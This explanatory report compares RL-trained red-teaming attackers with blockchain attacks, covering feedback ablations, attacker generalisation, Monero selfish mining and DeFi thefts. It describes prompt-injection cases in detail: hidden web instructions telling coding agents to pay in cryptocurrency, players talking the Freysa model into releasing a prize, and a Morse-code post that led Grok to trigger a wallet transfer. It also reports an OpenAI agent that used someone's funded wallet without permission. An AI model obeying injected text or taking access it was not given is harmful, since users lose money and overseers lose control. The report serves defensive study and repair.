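| No update on the target's latest behaviour | 437 | 36.8% |
| History from other tasks in place of its own | 427 | 36.0% |
| No record of its earlier attempts | 425 | 35.8% |
| No feedback of any kind | 351 | 29.6% |

The 9-point drop without any feedback is too large to be chance. The other drops, of 2 to 3 points, are less certain because each version was run only once, and the success rate against this target varied by about a point between repeats of the main experiment.

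The attacker did almost as well with another task's history as with no updates on the target's behaviour. This is odd, because if feedback helped mainly by revealing something about this particular target, feedback from the wrong task should have been much less useful. Part of the 9-point drop may instead have occurred because the attacker had learned to work with feedback and had never trained without it. An attacker trained without feedback might have done better than 29.6%, so this experiment could overstate the value of access.

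Wallace and colleagues tested a more basic kind of access: whether the attacker can query the target at all. An ordinary GPT-5.5 model that had to submit one attack without trying it first did about as well as human red-teamers. It did significantly better when it could test attacks on the target. But testing gives an attacker both more attempts and more information, and this comparison does not separate their effects.

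Another experiment compared two attackers that made the same number of attempts. One made them independently, while the other made them in sequence and saw each result before writing the next attempt. The second succeeded more often, and its lead was clearest when both had many attempts. The attacker in this experiment was also a prompted model with fixed weights, so the benefit came from seeing results, not from RL.

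GPT-Red has more access than an outsider but less than a developer. It usually receives the user's latest message and the text it may alter, and it can make a limited number of queries. After the target's run, it sometimes receives a full record and often the probabilities of the target's words. Wallace and colleagues designed these conditions to represent a realistic attacker, but many outsiders would see much less.

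Chen and colleagues removed comparisons between candidate attacks from their RL attacker's training feedback, while keeping its access to the target the same. The attacker lost only 2.5 percentage points against an easier target, but the comparisons mattered more against a harder one, where successes were rare. This supports OpenAI's point that an attacker needs more feedback than pass or fail when it seldom succeeds. But Chen and colleagues provided the richer feedback without seeing inside the target, so it doesn't require privileged access.

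None of these experiments directly tested the Atlas advantage. A direct test would involve training two RL attackers from the same starting model with the same number of queries, and letting only one read the target's reasoning. Together, the experiments make it likely that seeing the effects of each attempt helps an attacker, and that seeing the target's reasoning helps further. They do not show how much of the benefit would remain after each attacker had trained with its own level of access.

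### Developers and outsiders

How much an attacker can see and copy depends mostly on whether the attacker is the developer or an outsider, and only partly on whether the target is a blockchain or an AI system. A thief can copy a contract on a public chain as well as its developers can, but usually only the developer can copy a closed AI system. OpenAI's simulator lets its attacker test attacks much as a forked chain would, and also shows it the target's reasoning, which no contract provides. An outsider attacking the same agent is more like a miner who cannot see the blocks that rivals are withholding.

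So limited observability is a weak objection to transfer when a developer tests its own system, but a much stronger one when an outsider does. It also makes a failed search harder to interpret, because an outsider who finds no attack may have seen too little, made too few attempts or run out of time.

Two differences remain even for developers. They have to run an attack many times to learn how often it works, and although they can see every weight, they can't read the weights as an auditor reads a contract, because there is no single line where a check is missing. Internal access is still useful. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which white-box tests found dangerous behaviour that question-and-answer testing had missed.

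The Atlas attacker uses the agent's privileged reasoning only while it searches for an attack. The malicious email it writes needs no special access to work, and an outsider who happened to write the same text could send it. This avoids the mistake in WeRLman's simulator, where the attacker's strategy depended, each time it ran, on knowing fees that no real miner could foresee. Because the search uses privileged access, the developer's success rate may overstate how easily outsiders would find an attack, but the faults it finds can still be real.

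## Results on unseen targets and live systems

A trained attacker's success shows only that it beat one target, on one set of goals, by one measure. Red-teaming researchers can change any of these and see how often the attacker still succeeds. Blockchain researchers can also compare their predictions with what miners and thieves have done with real money.

### New goals for a trained attacker

In April 2026, researchers at NVIDIA published *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, which tests an attacker on goals it had not seen in training. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters and ordinary safety training.

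The goals came from garak, an open-source tool that tests language models and has a detector for each kind of misbehaviour. The researchers trained the attacker on 15 goals, most of them forms of offensive language such as insults, threats and profanity. The goals they held back mostly involved code, such as making the target write malware or import software packages that don't exist.

For each goal, a much larger model wrote specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and five yes-or-no questions for a judge to answer about the target's response. Combining the examples with the disguises gave 36,220 training prompts, and the attacker turned each one into an attack. In the best training run, the target model judged its own responses. The attacker earned 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 if its output was too badly formatted to contain an attack, under the best reward scheme.

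RL raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the training goals, but only from 21% to 29% on the new goals. Another version, trained against a different target, reached 38% on the new goals. The researchers had picked their best version by its results on the training goals, which favoured an attacker that generalised less well. Three passes through the data gave the best results on the training goals, but success on some of the new goals peaked earlier.

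Some of the drop may come from the scoring. A language model judged results on the training goals, while garak's detectors, which mostly match fixed patterns, judged results on the new ones. The malware detector checks only whether the response contains code, so it counts harmless code as a success and misses malware in programming languages it doesn't recognise. On some goals, both the trained and the untrained attacker scored zero because the larger model had changed the goal when it wrote the prompts. In one case, the detector checked for an image link, but the prompts did not make clear that the target had to produce an image. These zeros lower both averages but don't measure the attacker's skill.

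The experiment is less informative about new targets because it tested only two small models, and the best version had trained against one of them. DialTree is better evidence, since it trained against one small model and then did well against 12 others. Mining strategies also carry over between similar targets, as Bitcoin's best strategy did to Ethereum. In both cases the attacker kept the same kind of goal. Changing the goal seems to reduce performance more than changing the target, although no experiment has compared the two.

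Training also made the successful attacks slightly less varied. Among the trained versions of the model, the more successful ones produced more varied attacks, whereas other studies have found a trade-off between success and variety.

The researchers then added a reward for attacks that differed from a fixed collection of the untrained model's attacks. In one setup, this slightly reduced success on the training goals but increased success on the new ones, and the attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. In the setup that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed, and the attacker rarely succeeded even on the training goals.

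The researchers could not explain the collapse and lacked the computing power to investigate it. The balance between the two rewards may have caused it. The appendix gives the reward for success in these runs as 0.2 instead of 1. If that is not a misprint, an attacker could have gained more by being unusual than by succeeding, though the run that went well used the same values. Another weakness is that the reward for unusual attacks compares each attack only with the untrained model's attacks, so an attacker could keep earning it by repeating one unusual text.

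### From smart contracts to other software

Xiao and colleagues argue that the abilities their agents used against smart contracts "extend to all kinds of software". They reason that exploiting smart contracts and exploiting other software require similar skills, such as following a program's control flow, checking how it handles extreme values, and writing code fluently. This is plausible, but they tested only smart contracts.

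Cheng and colleagues later reported results for Claude Mythos Preview on two benchmarks of ordinary software as well as on SCONE-bench. ExploitBench contains 41 past flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process in 21 cases, and no other model did so with the same software and instructions. ExploitGym contains 898 past flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and open-source projects. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 of them within two hours, compared with 15 for Claude Opus 4.6.

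One model therefore led all three benchmarks, which is evidence that these abilities are correlated, but not that training on contracts improves a model's attacks on browsers. A larger model with better general training would probably be better at both, even without training on smart contracts.

The abilities also develop at different rates. Claude Opus 4.5 could exploit most of the recent contracts in SCONE-bench, but on ExploitBench only Opus 4.6 and later models got beyond triggering the flaw. A forecast of browser results based on contract results at that point would have been too high.

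The depthfirst experiment, in which training on smart-contract audits improved an agent's results on ordinary software, comes closer to measuring the effect of training.

No published study appears to have taken an attacker, search algorithm or training method developed for blockchains and tested it in AI red-teaming. The case for transfer must therefore rest on indirect evidence, including how well the results of each kind of search predict what happens on live systems.

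### Selfish mining on a live network

The mining models can be checked against few real cases, because large-scale selfish mining is rarely documented. The best-measured case began in August 2025, when Qubic, a blockchain network that directs its members' computers to outside tasks, used them against the privacy-focused currency Monero. Qubic advertised a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining.

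*Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero* (Lee and Kim, 2025) tested those claims. Monero hides who mined each block, so Lee and Kim combined records from Monero nodes, Qubic's instructions to its miners, data collected by Monero users, and keys that Qubic published after each week. They attributed 13,782 of 58,944 blocks (about 23%) to Qubic. Its share exceeded half in a few individual hours but never reached 51% over a whole day.

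Lee and Kim then picked out ten periods in which the network kept discarding unusually many blocks, a sign of selfish mining. They also estimated that γ, the share of honest miners who build on the attacker's block in a tie, was close to zero, probably because Qubic's blocks tended to reach other miners late. At γ = 0, an attacker needs more than a third of the mining power to profit from Eyal and Sirer's strategy. The table compares Qubic's results with what their formula gives for this case.

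| Period | Qubic's share of blocks found | Share of accepted blocks, by the formula | Actual share of accepted blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| P2 | 38.3% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| P1 | 35.3% | 37.3% | 38.0% |
| P9 | 34.4% | 35.3% | 34.4% |
| P3 | 33.8% | 34.2% | 35.9% |
| P4 | 33.7% | 34.0% | 33.3% |
| P7 | 32.6% | 32.0% | 31.2% |
| P6 | 32.2% | 31.3% | 30.8% |
| P5 | 31.8% | 30.5% | 28.9% |
| P8 | 26.1% | 21.0% | 22.9% |
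| P10 | 23.8% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

In all five periods when Qubic had less than a third of the mining power, it got a smaller share than honest mining would have given it. Above a third, it gained in two periods, broke even in one and lost in two. The formula's predictions are within two percentage points of the actual share in every period except P2. This is a close fit for a 2013 model that ignores network delay. Most periods contain only a few hundred blocks, so chance alone could move a share by about two points.

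P2 is the exception because Qubic's operation seems to have broken down. Six times within about 95 minutes, it mined two competing blocks on the same parent, which wastes work. It also lost all 14 of its ties in that period.

Lee and Kim are more cautious about the models. They stress that no single strategy explains the whole campaign, since Qubic sometimes released its blocks earlier than Eyal and Sirer's strategy would, and in most periods it won ties more often than γ = 0 implies. They also found that Qubic gained later, when slower block production had made Monero's mining puzzle easier. Even so, over the ten periods and the gaps that followed them, Qubic got 11,045 accepted blocks, 4.0% fewer than it could have expected from honest mining.

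An attacker like SquirRL's, trained to maximise its share of blocks, would have learned to mine honestly for much of this time. Qubic may have had other incentives, since it promoted the campaign and used the proceeds to support its own token. Lee and Kim note that an attacker might also benefit from damaging a rival currency. Price data show no obvious payoff of either kind. By mid-October Monero's price was 1.0% below its level at the start of August, and Qubic's token had lost 43.2%. Qubic may still have benefited from the attention. A simulator that counts only blocks can correctly predict that an attack will lose money and still fail to predict that someone will launch it.

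The campaign also differed from the models in what each side could see. Monero users found a way to reconstruct some of Qubic's hidden blocks from messages on Qubic's network, and tried to publish them first. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages, and later by leaving transactions out of the blocks it shared with its miners, so that outsiders could no longer rebuild a complete block in time. Nobody knows whether the early publication affected Qubic's earnings. A trained attacker would have needed a simulator in which the defenders watch and respond, and none of the mining studies built one.

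The low value of γ may be one reason selfish mining is rare, since the often-quoted 25% threshold assumes that honest miners split evenly in a tie, and a lower γ raises it. One campaign on one network isn't enough to tell whether the same is true of Bitcoin, where blocks may spread differently.

### Theft from live contracts

DeFi thefts, by contrast, are common. Xiao and colleagues report that in November 2025 an attacker stole more than $120 million from the trading service Balancer by exploiting code that rounded numbers in the wrong direction. They presume that skilled people carried out the thefts of 2025, and they do not link RL to any of those thefts.

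The record supports testing on copied blockchains. Xiao and colleagues' agents found two new flaws in simulation, and other people soon exploited both on the real chain. An anonymous "white-hat" hacker used one to rescue the money at risk and return it to its owners, and a thief used the other to take about $1,000.

Testing on a copied blockchain can show that an exploit works, but the exploit's value depends on when someone uses it. The bug in the reward calculator was worth about $2,500 in the simulation but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when more money was available to take.

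These exploits probably carry over from simulation better than selfish mining does because they depend little on what other people do. A thief can finish within one transaction, before anyone can respond. Qubic's selfish mining took weeks and needed close to a third of a network's computing power, as well as opponents who behaved as expected.

### Attacks on live AI agents

Malicious prompt injection now also occurs outside the laboratory. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler discovered. In one, a website posing as software documentation contained hidden instructions for AI coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. In the other, a copy of a cryptocurrency service's website contained hidden text describing the copy as the real site.

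Zscaler tested 26 language models on these sites in a sandbox, using its own agent. Four models made the fraudulent payment. Two others accepted the fake cryptocurrency site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, no model accepted the fake one.

The success rate of four in 26, or about 15%, isn't directly comparable with the rates above 90% that Nasr and colleagues reached against most of the defences they tested. The website's owners had written one fixed text for any agent that read it, while Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence. A model that ignored the fixed text might still fail against an attacker who kept trying. Zscaler's test also can't show how many real agents paid, because that depends on which models people use and which sites their agents visit.

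Red-teaming predictions about AI agents are generally hard to check against real events. A theft from a smart contract appears on a public ledger, but when someone manipulates an agent into forwarding an email, the evidence is usually in the private records of the user or the company that runs the agent. A developer may know how often such attacks succeed, but outsiders mostly learn about the cases that somebody chooses to publish. Agents that control cryptocurrency are an exception because their losses are public.

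### Language models that hold money

Freysa was a game played for real money in November 2024. Its makers gave a language model control of a prize fund, told it never to release the money, and charged people to send it messages. The first message cost $10, each later one cost slightly more, and 70% of the fees went into the prize. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports that one of the 195 players won after 482 attempts. The winner persuaded the model that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, then offered a donation.

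The prize had reached $47,316 by then, and a message cost $449, according to The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*. A message was therefore worth sending for anyone with more than about a 1% chance of winning.

The case helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the target. The reward was as clear as in any DeFi exploit, because the money either moved or did not, but the target, a language model, was still hard to predict. Willison (2024) points out in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could inspect the game's source code and the model's instructions. But unlike someone reading a smart contract, Freysa's players had to pay for a message to find out whether the model would follow its rule against releasing money.

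A ledger therefore removes the problem of false successes but leaves two others. Players earned nothing for coming close, so the reward was as sparse as it is on a forked chain, and they couldn't calculate the result of an attempt in advance. The players were people, so the game doesn't show how well an RL attacker would cope with either problem.

In a later round of the game, players had five messages to evoke a feeling of love in the model and get it to say "I love you". Although a program could check for the phrase, nobody could verify the feeling. Someone won that round too, collecting $20,843. The makers had also hidden the model's instructions at first and revealed them over seven days. Because the two rounds differed in what players could see as well as in how they won, comparing them can't isolate the effect of the reward.

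A more damaging case followed in May 2026. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, had a cryptocurrency wallet created by another automated system, Bankrbot. According to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, someone posted a message in Morse code and Grok translated it in a public reply. The translation was an instruction to Bankrbot to send tokens, and Bankrbot sent the attacker three billion, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000. Bankrbot's developer said that 80% of the funds were later returned. CryptoSlate reconstructed the events from public posts after the original message had been deleted, so some details are uncertain.

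OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an incident record, notes that the attack did not rely on a flaw in a smart contract. A test of Grok alone might have found nothing wrong, since translating Morse code is a reasonable task for a chatbot. The harm came from connecting Grok to a system that treated its public replies as orders. SquirRL's attack on Casper similarly combined mining and voting rules that looked safe when studied separately. In both cases, a search had to cover the combined system to find the attack, and a reward based on the final balance would have detected it.

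A balance can also change with no attacker involved. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, describe an agent that meant to tip someone $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, reports that an internal OpenAI model failed to get free tokens for testing an app, then used somebody's funded wallet without permission. The wallet was on a test network, where the tokens had little real value.

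A red team that counted every unauthorised transfer as a successful attack would credit its attacker with mistakes like these. The team can correct for them by running the same agent on the same tasks without an attack and counting the transfers that still occur. This control run is unnecessary for SCONE-bench, because a smart contract does nothing until someone calls it.

### Repairing a rule and repairing a model

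A repair is much easier to verify in a blockchain than in a language model. If a developer corrects a contract and the old exploit fails on a copy of the chain, it will fail every time from that starting state. With a language model, an attack that fails once after retraining may work on the next attempt. The developer would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the attack now works less than 1% of the time, and that result would apply only to the exact text tested.

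Variants of an attack are the greater concern. Microsoft's jointly trained defender improved least against unfamiliar jailbreaks. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* leaves open whether its attacks would be useful for retraining a target. Freysa's makers ran a second game with cheaper messages, and The Block reports that someone won it "in a similar way", taking another $12,920. This is weak evidence about whether repairs work, since the makers of a contest may want it to be winnable.

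Changing a protocol's rules doesn't rule out variants of an attack, but researchers can search for them systematically, as Sapirshtein and colleagues did for random tie-breaking. After Qubic's campaign, Monero's developers discussed rules that would give less weight to blocks released late. Researchers could test such a rule in a simulator by running the same attack against it and then training a new attacker against it. Lee and Kim warn that these rules depend on assumptions about how quickly blocks spread, so a fix that works in simulation could still fail on the live network.

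Smart contract developers can be surer than AI developers that a repair works, but they may have no way to install it. Marino and Juels note that usually nobody can change a contract's code once it is on the blockchain, and that nobody can normally reverse a completed theft. Exceptions include currencies whose issuers can freeze funds. A company that runs a closed AI system can replace the model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the agent in Atlas.

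When an AI system can act, developers can put some of the protection in ordinary code outside the model. After the theft from Grok's wallet, Bankrbot's developer blocked commands from Grok's account. According to CryptoSlate, an earlier version had a similar block, but the developer lost it when rewriting the software. Running old attacks against each new version would probably have caught the omission, a check that is as useful for an AI agent as for a contract.

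CryptoSlate also recommends limits on spending and a fixed list of approved recipients, both enforced outside the model. Marino and Juels suggest requiring a person's signature for transfers. A spending limit works no matter how an attacker words the request, so a developer can test it almost as rigorously as a contract. The limit doesn't make the model harder to fool, and an attacker can still steal up to that amount. It also doesn't help with a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, because there is no transaction to block.
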